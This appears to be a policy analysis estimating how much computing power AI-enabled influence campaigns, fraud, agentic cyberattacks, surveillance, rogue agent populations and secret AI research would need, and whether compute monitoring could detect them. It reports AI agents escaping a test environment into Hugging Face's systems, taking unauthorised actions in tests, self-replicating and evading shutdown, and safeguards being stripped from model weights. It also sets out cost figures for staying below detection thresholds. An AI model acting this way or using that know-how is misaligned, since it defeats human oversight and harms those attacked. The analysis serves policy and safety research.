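King's College London's *Weaponising AI* argues that the danger lies in false identities that talk to people over many turns and last from one election to the next. But the study it quotes, by Lin and colleagues, offers little evidence that more elaborate conversation is more persuasive. The more the model tried to answer objections in advance, the less people changed their minds, although it may have done this mostly with people who were already resisting. The accuracy of the model's claims made no substantial difference to how much it persuaded people. If that holds generally, a propagandist gains little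 by using extra computing power to check facts.

People in experiments have agreed to take part, but a propagandist would have to find 50 million people willing to talk to a stranger every day. The owner of a popular chatbot already has such an audience. But the chatbot's existence and heavy use of computing would already be public knowledge, so an investigator would have to find out what it was telling people.

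DiResta (2026) points out in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it is still uncertain whether influence campaigns change opinions at all. Until somebody measures this effect, the argument that larger operations achieve more rests mainly on intuition.

### Whether a limit would at least cap the scale

Puri argues that a campaign's impact often doesn't match its scale. The disinformation network around the British referendum posted fewer than 100,000 tweets, and Puri describes it as thought to have influenced a major political event. Puri is responding to the argument that computing limits can be useful without stopping every campaign. On that view, if harm grows with the number of people an operator can reach, holding operators to small machines keeps the harm small.

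That example is limited evidence that persuasion changes votes, because Puri reports only that it was thought to have influenced one and doesn't measure the effect. A case from 2026 is somewhat better evidence, at least about reach. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026) relays figures from Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). Meta removed 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts whose operators in Iran had posed as American students, activists and graphic designers. About 79,400 accounts followed them. This appears to be the Iranian campaign in the New York Times investigation. IntelEye reported having about thirty times as many working accounts and attracting little attention. Follower counts don't measure persuasion, but the comparison suggests that a few convincing characters can reach more people than many unconvincing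 ones.

CopyCop is a similar case. It registered 35 American-themed sites in January 2025, and Recorded Future found only six that had carried the network's own invented stories or come up on social media. The others republished rewritten news. The stories that spread did so because sympathetic influencers shared them, and the size of the influencers' audiences did not depend on how much text CopyCop could generate.

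More basically, a cap of fifty servers would not constrain any posting campaign that researchers have described, because it would allow hundreds of millions of posts a day. To constrain one, the cap would have to be a small fraction of one server, and it would then apply to a large share of a city's offices. A fifty-server cap could more plausibly limit mass conversation. If an authority kept every unidentified customer below fifty servers, and could stop one operator from posing as many customers, that operator could hold at most about 13 million conversations a day with the reference model. The value of this limit depends on evidence about persuasion that is still missing, and on how much smaller a model the operator can use.

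A cap would do little to prevent fraud, even though each extra victim brings the criminal more money. The fraudsters in the Ubiquiti case took more than $46 million from one company, and Puri needed at most 25,000 emails to simulate the attack.

### What platforms, banks and phone networks can see

Social media companies used to catch fake accounts partly because people in troll farms repeated themselves. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) argues that AI has removed much of this advantage, because a model can write every post differently. It cites a study in which AI-generated election disinformation passed for human journalism in more than half of cases. Text filters also work poorly against fraud. Puri observes that the script for a fraudulent phone call may read much like one for an honest sales call.

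Besides the text, a platform knows when each account was created, from which device and internet address, which phone number confirmed it, and which other accounts it follows or answers. A thousand accounts controlled by one server must share some of these details unless the operator pays for separate ones. Tech Edition's *Meta outlines evolving scam and influence threats in latest adversarial report* describes how Meta has extended its systems for analysing patterns of interaction, instead of relying on content alone. AI agents may learn to imitate these patterns too. In the Jerusalem Post's summary, Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University warns that they can blend in and look more like human users.

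Websites also leave traces. CopyCop's 35 American-themed sites went up on the same day and almost certainly shared one server. The network registered its French sites with at least 43 throwaway email addresses, using many of them for batches of sites. Investigators who found one site could use these shared details to find others. Sometimes a person exposes an operation by leaking documents. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that researchers obtained leaked internal documents of GoLaxy, a Chinese company that appears to have used AI for influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

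Fraudsters have to collect money, so banks can see signs of fraud that nobody else can. In a scam like the one at Ubiquiti, an employee sends a large sum to an account the company has never paid before. The bank can see that the payment is unusual for that customer, and perhaps that other victims have paid into the same account. According to FBI figures that Puri quotes, business email compromise cost $2.9 billion in 2023. A fraudster with a better model can write a more convincing request, but still needs an account in someone's name and has to replace it when a bank closes it.

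Phone companies can see who is calling whom without listening to what they say. They can spot a number that dials thousands of strangers, is seldom called back and is presented as belonging to a bank in another country, whether the speaker is a person or a cloned voice. This pattern is harder to spot when a fraudster makes only a few calls to chosen victims, and phone companies cannot see it at all when the calls go through an encrypted messaging app. Clinics and delivery firms also dial thousands of people, so blocking numbers on volume alone would cut off many honest callers.

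Each of these companies can also act without knowing whether AI was involved. If a bank delays a customer's first payment to an account by a day, the victim has time to call the relative or manager whose voice they think they heard.

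## Long cyberattack campaigns run by agents

Measurements from 2026 suggest that an agent can break into a company's network without using enough computing power for someone to notice. The agent may work for hours, and at every step it sends the record of its work so far back through the model, so it processes far more tokens than a chatbot that answers a question. Even so, a full attempt at a job that would take an expert about 20 hours uses less than an hour of the reference server's time. To fill the fifty servers at the lowest reporting threshold, an attacker would have to make tens of thousands of such attempts or search thousands of programs for flaws.

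### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The most useful measurements come from cyber ranges, simulated networks on which AISI tests how far an agent can get without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The agent must complete 32 steps to reach its goal and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI now estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, but an earlier paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimated 14 hours, so the comparison with human work is rough. The agent starts inside the network, the designers built in a route to the goal, and nobody defends the machines.

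The same paper compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Giving a model 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved its results by up to 59 percent. The researchers saw no sign of the gains levelling off, and an operator needed no special skill to get them. But the relation was roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of steps. An operator who wants the same gain again needs a billion tokens, and then ten billion.

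Better models made a larger difference. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. The best single attempt in the paper stopped after 22 steps.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first agent to finish the range, in April 2026, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (2026). A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished it in six of ten attempts. That version was also the first model to finish the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on a power plant.

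| Model | Weights | Reported in 2026 | Attempts that finished The Last Ones | Average step reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Closed | May | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | May | 3 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | July | None | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July | 1 of 10 | 17 |

### What open-weight models can do, and at what price

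*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, is AISI's first comparison of open and closed models on these tests. It covers GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a less capable Anthropic model released seven months earlier. On 70 shorter hacking tasks, with at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the open models trailed by only four or five months. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier.

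A 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with either of the Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI based the open-weight figures on the developers' advertised prices but ran the models elsewhere, so actual costs may differ. None of these four models finished the range, so the figures are for failed attempts. They are far below the $12,500 that one commentator estimated in April for an attempt with Mythos Preview. Crosley explains that this estimate priced every token as output, at five times the rate for input.

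Spending more would probably not have helped GLM-5.2. It kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

Kimi K3 got further a few days later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records one completion in ten attempts, the first by an open-weight model. That result is statistically compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 1 in 400 to nearly 1 in 2. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access.

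#### GLM-5.3

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August. In September, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber tasks and put it about four months behind the best American models. Twelve days later, Anthropic published a more alarming assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that the model could build complete exploits (working attacks that use a software flaw) without human help.

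Both assessments used ExploitBench, a test based on 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, but they scored it differently and compared GLM-5.3 with different models. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic counted only complete exploits, finding 50 in 410 attempts by GLM-5.3 and 56 in 410 by Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release publicly in April. CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, scoring GLM-5.3 at 61.1 percent and the best American model at 100 percent. Both results can hold if GLM-5.3 is close to the best model of April but well behind the best of September.

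Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and Vonk points out that its conclusions suit its business. But other testers have found much the same abilities. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, although GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar test. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at writing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). By early October, Crosley had found no published result for GLM-5.3 on The Last Ones.

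The model's safeguards add little to an attacker's need for computing power. Fasano and colleagues got past them with simple methods in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. The most thorough method, removing the refusals from the weights, took about 2,200 accelerator-hours (11.5 server-days) and cost $4,400. That is much more computing than a single attack takes, but an attacker can skip this step because other people put altered versions online within days of the release.

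### From tokens to server time

An agent's tokens are mostly input. Suppose that 95 million of the 100 million tokens are input and 5 million are output. DeepSeek's service handled an average of 73,700 input tokens a second on each server when it could take 56 percent of them from the cache. At that speed, one attempt takes

95,000,000 ÷ 73,700 + 5,000,000 ÷ 14,800 = 1,289 + 338 = 1,627 seconds, or 27 minutes

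A thousand attempts take 19 server-days. The result depends heavily on the cache.

| Share of input from the cache | One attempt | A thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 minutes | 38 server-days |
| 56 percent, as in DeepSeek's service | 27 minutes | 19 server-days |
| 95 percent, as in CoreWeave's tests of agents | 8 minutes | 6 server-days |

The prices that AISI reported offer a check on the estimates in the table. At $34 an hour for a B300 server, $46 pays for 81 minutes and $1.19 for about two. Prices include a profit, or sometimes a subsidy, so they measure computing only loosely, but they suggest that the estimates are not wildly wrong.

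Kimi K3 has 2.8 times as many active parameters as the reference model, so an attempt with K3 would take about 76 minutes if its speed fell in proportion. If one in ten attempts succeeded, an attacker would need an average of 13 hours of server time to finish a network like The Last Ones. If K3's true success rate were only 1 in 400, the attacker would need an average of three weeks on one server.

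An amateur could use far more computing power. At the speeds Lambda measured for K3 on two servers, without a cache, one attempt might take as much as 1.5 server-days. At that rate, a thousand attempts would fill fifty servers for a month. A provider could notice an attacker using that much, but the rent would exceed a million dollars, so the attacker would have a strong reason to make the setup more efficient first.

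The attack uses the equivalent of 27 minutes of the server's full capacity, but writing its 5 million tokens at K3's single-user speed would take almost 12 hours. In one of Anthropic's sessions, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 worked for eight hours to turn the public details of a Chrome fix into a working exploit. A researcher spent 20 minutes on the session, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, enough to rent a B300 server for 36 minutes.

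An attack can therefore last all day and still use very little computing power. A provider that rented out the server would see a machine in use for a day, as it does with most of its customers.

### Attacks that agents have already carried out

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers used its own model, Claude, to carry out most of the work. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American defence consultancy Booz Allen, describes it as the first large campaign of this kind conducted almost entirely by AI. The attackers used Claude through Anthropic's service, so Anthropic was able to catch them by examining their requests and could close their accounts.

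On a hosted service, a long attack is easier to catch than a short question. The commentator mtslive argues in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* that a user might get one forbidden question past a filter by wording it carefully, but would find it much harder to hide a 32-step network takeover that uses 100 million tokens. The service has thousands of chances to recognise the attack and needs only one. Self-hosting removes this advantage because the agent's long, incriminating record stays on a machine that the attacker controls.

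A similar campaign would have used too little computing power to be detected that way. Suppose that attackers with an open-weight model chose 30 organisations and made 100 full attempts against each. Those 3,000 attempts would take 56 server-days, or four weeks on two servers. Renting the H100 servers would cost about $22,000.

In July 2026, a model being tested found previously unknown flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off the intrusion. In August, according to Booz Allen, suspected Chinese attackers reportedly used autonomous agents against several government bodies in an Asian country.

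The July incident would have been especially hard to detect from computing records, because the computing belonged to a legitimate test. AISI has had a milder version of this problem. Crosley reports AISI's disclosure that in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber test, agents with internet access took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI found no resulting harm and paused its riskiest tests. An authority would have learned nothing new about either operator from a rule requiring large users of computing to identify themselves.

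No comparable case yet involves GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its weights were released. Lambert takes this as a reason to doubt the case for banning open-weight models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence that the abilities Anthropic measured do not immediately lead to disasters. It is weaker evidence that nobody is using the model for attacks, because victims can seldom tell which model an attacker ran and investigations often take longer than a month.

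### Searching thousands of programs for flaws

An attacker can also use agents to look for unknown flaws in software before choosing a target. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe expects attackers to do this secretly with open-weight models. This search is the activity in this area most likely to need a lot of computing power, because there is always another program to examine.

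Z.ai has already run such a search and published the results. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company listed 2,436 flaws that GLM-5.3 found in 269 open-source projects. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) adds that Z.ai rated 1,097 of them as medium to high in severity and that some were about 40 years old. In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

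Z.ai's published figures do not include how much computing was used. If an agent used a billion tokens on each project, ten times the budget for an attempt at The Last Ones, each project would take 4.5 hours on the reference server, with a little over half the input coming from the cache. All 269 projects would take 51 server-days, which is about a day on fifty servers or seven weeks on one.

A search of 10,000 programs would take about 1,900 server-days, or 38 days on fifty servers. Renting those H100 servers would cost $720,000. A cloud company would notice a new customer of that size and might check who owned it. If the customer were willing to wait six months, ten or eleven servers would be enough.

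Attackers are under some pressure to search quickly. Defenders run the same searches on the same programs, and a flaw loses much of its value to an attacker once the program's developer has fixed it. This puts attackers and defenders in a spending race. An attacker who wants to find many flaws before defenders do has a reason to rent many servers at once, which makes this search more visible than most of the harms considered so far.

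But a search for software flaws would still be hard to recognise as harmful. A security company that checks open-source software for its clients uses the same models on the same code, so a provider cannot use chip-hours or network traffic to tell the two apart. Even a provider that could read the agent's work would see a list of flaws, and would have to find out whether the customer meant to report them. Governments are the organisations most likely to want thousands of secret flaws, and they often have their own computers rather than using a provider's.

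Most attackers need far less computing power. An attacker targeting a particular company has to find a flaw in the few programs that company uses. The attacker Seger and colleagues describe, who needs only one critical vulnerability, might find it with a few server-days of searching. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in about one in eight attempts, but that average may hide large differences between flaws. If the model succeeds almost every time with a few flaws and never with the rest, repeating the attempt won't help an attacker who has one of the harder flaws.

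#### Sorting the results

Someone has to check the flaws an agent reports, because they often turn out to be harmless or already known. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites the paper that introduced CyberGym, another test of how well agents find flaws. Agents in that paper produced 759 crashes, and the researchers checked them by hand and confirmed nine previously unknown flaws, or about one for every 84 crashes. At that rate, an attacker who wanted a hundred flaws would have to check about 8,400 crashes. If each took an hour, that would take one person about four years of full-time work.

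AISI met the same difficulty when it used models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform. The project cost less than £1,000 in tokens, according to Crosley, but the institute's most experienced engineers had to pick out the reports that mattered. Human labour may therefore limit a large search before computing does. As models improve, they will do more of the sorting, so searches will use more tokens and fewer people.

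Tests may also exaggerate how well models find new flaws. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed. A model that remembers the original code can spot what someone has changed, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that was already in the original. Z.ai's list is better evidence of how well models find new flaws because it consists of flaws in real projects, although the company compiled it to promote its own model.

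### If the network has defenders

UK AISI's undefended ranges are easier than most real targets, and agents are not penalized for setting off alarms, as both UK AISI and CAISI note. AISI has written that its results do not show how well the models would do against defended systems. An attacker might need many more attempts, and therefore more computing power, against a company with a competent security team.

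If the attempts are independent, the average requirement is as follows.

| Chance of success per attempt | Average number of attempts | Server-days | Time on fifty servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 19 | 9 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 188 | 4 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,883 | 38 days |

(Each attempt uses 100 million tokens, with 56 percent of the input from the cache.)

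If defenders cut an attacker's chance of success from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000, the attacker would need about 10,000 attempts, which would take four days on fifty servers or a month on six. The objection is right that real attacks need more computing than the range suggests, but the starting amount is so small that it can grow a thousandfold and still be easy to hide.

If an attacker made 10,000 attempts at one company, each failure would give the defenders another chance to notice, close the way in and change the passwords. The attempts would then no longer be independent, and later ones would be less likely to work. The company would very probably know about thousands of failed intrusions well before any cloud provider questioned how much computing power the attacker was buying.

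An agent can make longer attempts instead of more attempts, but this takes a lot of computing power. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives an example in which a model succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent of the time with 50 million. If every attempt used all its tokens, the short attempts would need 40 million tokens per success and the long ones 167 million. The short attempts in that example use fewer tokens per success, but they give defenders more failed attempts to notice, and some tasks are impossible without a long attempt. Agents solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Beyond a certain length, the number of tokens needed per success rises again because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already failed.

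Attackers who don't care whom they hit don't need to try the same target twice. A criminal gang could use the same 188 server-days to make one attempt at each of 10,000 organisations. If one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the gang would break into a hundred networks.

### What the target's own records would show

Most company computers keep logs of who signed in, which programs ran, which machines exchanged data and how much data left the network. Investigators can use these logs to detect an intrusion without knowing how much computing power the attacker used. For example, an employee's account that starts opening files across twenty machines at three in the morning is suspicious whether a person or an agent is using it.

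Whether anyone notices an agent's attack depends on the log-monitoring software. AISI tested an agent on a copy of its research platform with the same detection systems as the real one. A model found a chain of five weaknesses for less than £150 in tokens. Crosley reports that a basic commercial alerting system raised no security alerts about the agent's activity, while a more advanced monitor correctly flagged some of its more aggressive behaviour as unusual. This was one exercise on one platform, but it is the closest AISI has published to a test against real defences.

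Agents may currently be easier to detect than they need to be. According to The Decoder, much of what they do on the test ranges would look suspicious on a real network. The ranges give them no reason to be careful, so it is unclear how they would behave if an alarm ended the attempt. AISI plans to add active defences to its tests, which should help to answer this.

Logs can also help trace the attacker. If they contain the internet address of a rented server, its provider can look up the account that paid for it. Tracing is harder if the address belongs to another victim's computer, and may be impossible if the model ran on hardware at the attacker's home. The logs would seldom show which model the attacker used, but defenders usually don't need to know.

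Small organisations are the most vulnerable. K3 can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network, and a dentist's office or a village council is unlikely to have anyone reading its logs. Prompt security updates would probably protect them better than any monitoring of computing power. Anthropic's session with the smaller GLM-5.3 began with a fix that Chrome's developers had already published. A user who installed the fix within eight hours would have been protected before the exploit was ready.

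## Harms that grow with the number of machines: surveillance and large agent populations

Some harms grow roughly in proportion to the computing power behind them, so a small version does little. Surveillance of a whole population is the clearest candidate. A government that wants to know what everybody is writing has to process all of it, whereas an attacker needs only one way into a network. With a thousandth of the computing power it needs, the government can cover only a thousandth of the people. Two other candidates are a large population of AI agents that no human controls and secret AI research by thousands of automated researchers. At full size, all three would exceed the lowest reporting threshold of about fifty servers, and the most thorough kind of surveillance would take a large share of the world's AI chips.

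### Reading a country's messages

Suppose that a state wants a language model to read 10,000 tokens a day from each of 300 million people. That is about 7,500 words per person, enough for a day's messages and searches or an hour of transcribed phone calls. The reference server reads 32,200 new tokens a second, so the state needs

300,000,000 × 10,000 ÷ (32,200 × 86,400) = 1,078 servers

About 470 servers would be enough if each processed 73,700 tokens a second, the rate DeepSeek's service reached with its cache. But a cache would help little here, because most of what people write each day is new. If the model also wrote a 200-token note on each person every day, the state would need another 47 servers.

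The 1,078 servers hold about 8,600 accelerators and draw 11 megawatts, not counting cooling. Renting them would cost $151 million a year, or about 50 cents for each person under surveillance. A cloud provider would notice such a customer, but the installation would still be small compared with the largest ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts.

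A state could also manage with far fewer servers. An 8-billion-parameter model might read all the messages on about 230. In a two-stage system, a very small classifier, with perhaps 100 million parameters, could read everything on about three servers and pass one message in a hundred to the larger model, which would need eleven. Those fourteen servers would cover the whole country and fall well below the lowest threshold. But the classifier would miss jokes, hints and private codes, so the state would lose some of the benefit it wanted from the larger model.

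A small system can also do serious harm if the state chooses whom to watch. The reference server could read a day's messages from 100,000 activists, journalists and their relatives, at 10,000 tokens per person, in under nine hours. Surveillance may also influence people whose messages are never read. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), a study of how ChatGPT answers requests about surveillance systems, cites an earlier warning that language models could make it cheaper to sort people by political dissent, and that people censor themselves when they think they are being monitored. A government could cause some of that self-censorship by reading a sample of messages and publicly punishing a few people. More computing power lets a government monitor more people, but the harm may grow much more slowly than the number monitored.

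### Watching every camera

Video takes far more computing than text. Suppose that a general model examines one frame a second from each of 100 million cameras, and that each frame counts as 250 tokens. The state needs

100,000,000 × 250 ÷ 32,200 = 776,000 servers

or about 340,000 at DeepSeek's higher speed with caching. The larger number comes to 6.2 million accelerators, drawing nearly 8 gigawatts before cooling. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that AI chips equal to between 12 and 16 million H100s were running in the whole world at the end of 2025. Watching the cameras would have taken between 39 and 52 percent of them. Servers with the newer GB300s would reduce the requirement to 139,000, which is still more than a million chips.

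Published prices suggest this estimate is about right. Jay Stanley, of the American Civil Liberties Union, reports that analysing streamed video with Google's Gemini model appears to cost roughly 10 cents an hour. An hour of video at one frame a second is 900,000 tokens, which would occupy the reference server for 28 seconds and cost 12 cents in rent. At Stanley's price, analysing video from 100 million cameras day and night would cost $88 billion a year.

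Few governments would pay that much to have a model process footage of empty corridors. They can instead sample the footage, or use simple software in the camera to select which frames to send to the model.

| What the general model examines | Reference servers |
|---|---|
| One frame a second from 100 million cameras | 776,000 |
| One frame a minute from the same cameras | 12,900 |
| One frame a minute, if only a tenth of the frames show a person and the camera discards the rest | 1,290 |
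| One frame a minute from 100,000 cameras in sensitive places | 13 |

One frame a minute is enough to follow somebody across a city, though it would miss most thefts.

Many surveillance tasks do not need a general model. A face-recognition model reduces each face to a list of numbers and compares the list with stored ones, which takes a tiny fraction of the arithmetic a general model needs. Licence-plate readers are simpler still. My Privacy Blog reports that readers made by the American company Flock Safety perform more than 20 billion scans a month, though this figure should be treated with caution. The blog describes the readers as small and solar-powered, and a small solar panel could not run a data-centre accelerator. When recognition happens inside the camera, the computing may never take place in a data centre, and an authority that counted accelerators would miss most of it.

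General models matter more for surveillance that has to interpret what people are doing. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) expects systems that enforce any rule the way speed cameras enforce speed limits, and that fine people on the spot. Such a system would have to analyse more than one frame a minute, using a model that could recognise many kinds of behaviour. The computing power needed to cover a country this way would be hard to hide.

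States already have much of the equipment for surveillance. According to Schneier on Security, China has over 600 million surveillance cameras, increasingly powered by AI. Running a general model on one frame per second from every camera would require 37 million accelerators, nearly twice as many as Epoch AI estimates the industry had sold by the end of 2025. In the United States, Quartz's *The AI surveillance state isn’t coming. It’s here* describes private camera databases that police can search on demand. These reports are good evidence of collection and narrow recognition, but little evidence of how much footage a general model examines. The number of accelerators required suggests that the share is small.

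### Agents that nobody controls

In 2024 the evaluation group METR described a threat it called rogue replication. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. An agent that runs on an open-weight model can start replicating more easily, because it can copy the weights without stealing them from a developer.

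*Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario that branches off from *AI 2027*, imagines about 100,000 rogue agents running by November 2026 and a million by early 2027. Seventy percent exist to earn money, mostly for the people who launched them, and 20 percent carry out cyberwarfare for states. Only 3 percent pursue destructive goals. These figures are one writer's guesses, and the dates look too early, since researchers testing small models in October 2026 still thought self-replication was months away. The figures are still useful for working out what such a population would need.

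Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Suppose each agent writes 100 tokens a second without a break, reads 19 tokens for every one it writes, and gets 95 percent of that input from the cache. One reference server can then run 103 agents, so 10,000 agents need 97 servers. OpenAI's model may be much larger than the reference model, which would have required correspondingly more servers. Agents also spend time waiting for programs to finish, which would reduce the number needed.

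| Agents | Reference servers | Power, excluding cooling | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 97 | 1 megawatt | $37,000 |
| 100,000 | 970 | 10 megawatts | $370,000 |
| 1 million | 9,700 | 97 megawatts | $3.7 million |

Each agent would have to earn about $3.70 a day to pay its rent. For 100,000 agents that comes to $136 million a year, just under 5 percent of the $2.9 billion that businesses lost to email fraud in 2023, according to FBI figures quoted by Puri. Taking that much from one kind of crime would be difficult, and money launderers would keep part of it. But the agents could also earn money from other crimes or from lawful work.

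A million agents would use about 78,000 accelerators, roughly half a percent of those running worldwide at the end of 2025, and could rent them under thousands of names. They have no reason to run in one building, where their power use of 97 megawatts, nearly a third of what Colossus needed, would make them easy to find. In the scenario, one provider notices several accounts that pay in cryptocurrency and run unusually large workloads. Governments then impose strict identity checks, but many agents get past them by hacking, inventing people or paying real people to help.

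Scattering the agents also takes many more accelerators than running them in a few large clusters. The estimate of 103 agents per server depends on one copy of the model handling many requests at once. If each agent had its own copy on its own accelerator, 100,000 agents would need 100,000 accelerators, about thirteen times as many as if they shared copies.

#### Tests of self-replication

Such a population could grow by itself only if its agents could take over new machines. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) described the first test of the whole copying process and concluded that existing systems could already complete it. Air and colleagues set a harder task, in which agents had to break into a second machine before copying a model to it.

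The open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33 percent of attempts while running on a single A100, an older data-centre chip. A larger Qwen model, running on two H100s, succeeded in 19 percent. These rates exclude attempts in which the model refused. Counting refusals as failures lowers the rates to 27 and 7 percent, but someone who wanted to launch such an agent would remove the refusals first. Claude Opus 4.6 installed a copy of the larger Qwen model in 81 percent of attempts, while Opus 4, released nine months earlier, did so in 6 percent. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one rented machine to three more, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

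Every target in these tests had one easily exploited weakness, no defences and a suitable accelerator. Machines like that are much rarer outside a laboratory, and they are so expensive that their owners would not leave a stranger's model running on them for long. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes sceptics who point out that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would look suspicious. This objection is strong for Kimi K3, whose files total 1,561 gigabytes, but much weaker for a model with 27 billion parameters, which takes up about 14 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter.

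Smaller models might not need data centres. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested whether models could spread across cheap connected devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. A 9-billion-parameter model got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence, though these simplified tests left out some security steps, according to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

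They thought such a population might double in a matter of days. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become a million in two months, unless it ran out of vulnerable devices or their owners unplugged them. No cloud provider would have a record of it, and it could not be shut down from any single place. But a million television boxes have very little computing power between them. If each wrote one token a second, together they would write as many tokens as 68 reference servers, but with a far weaker model. They could still do the ordinary damage of a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), such as flooding websites with traffic, which takes little reasoning. To do work that needs strong models in large numbers, the agents would have to gain access to data centres.

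METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR judged that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents did not have the means to make these deployments highly robust, but METR expected that to change substantially within months. The assessment was not a full audit, because the companies could redact information or withdraw silently. It mostly covered the companies' own models, but a rogue deployment of an open-weight model in a large data centre would also be hard to detect from total computing use. A thousand agents would fit on ten servers, too few to stand out in the total for a company with tens of thousands of servers.

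### Secret AI research

Someone might secretly use a large group of agents to develop a more capable AI model. Agents can already do much of the routine work. A Tom's Hardware article is titled *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80% of its merged code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had largely solved the test fifteen months later.

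Research agents need computing power both to run and to carry out their experiments. By the estimate above, running 10,000 agents takes 97 servers. A single training run of 10^25 operations takes about 67,500 server-days, as much as running those agents for almost two years. Experiments are therefore likely to use most of the computing power, unlike in mathematics, where an agent can often check a proof with very little.

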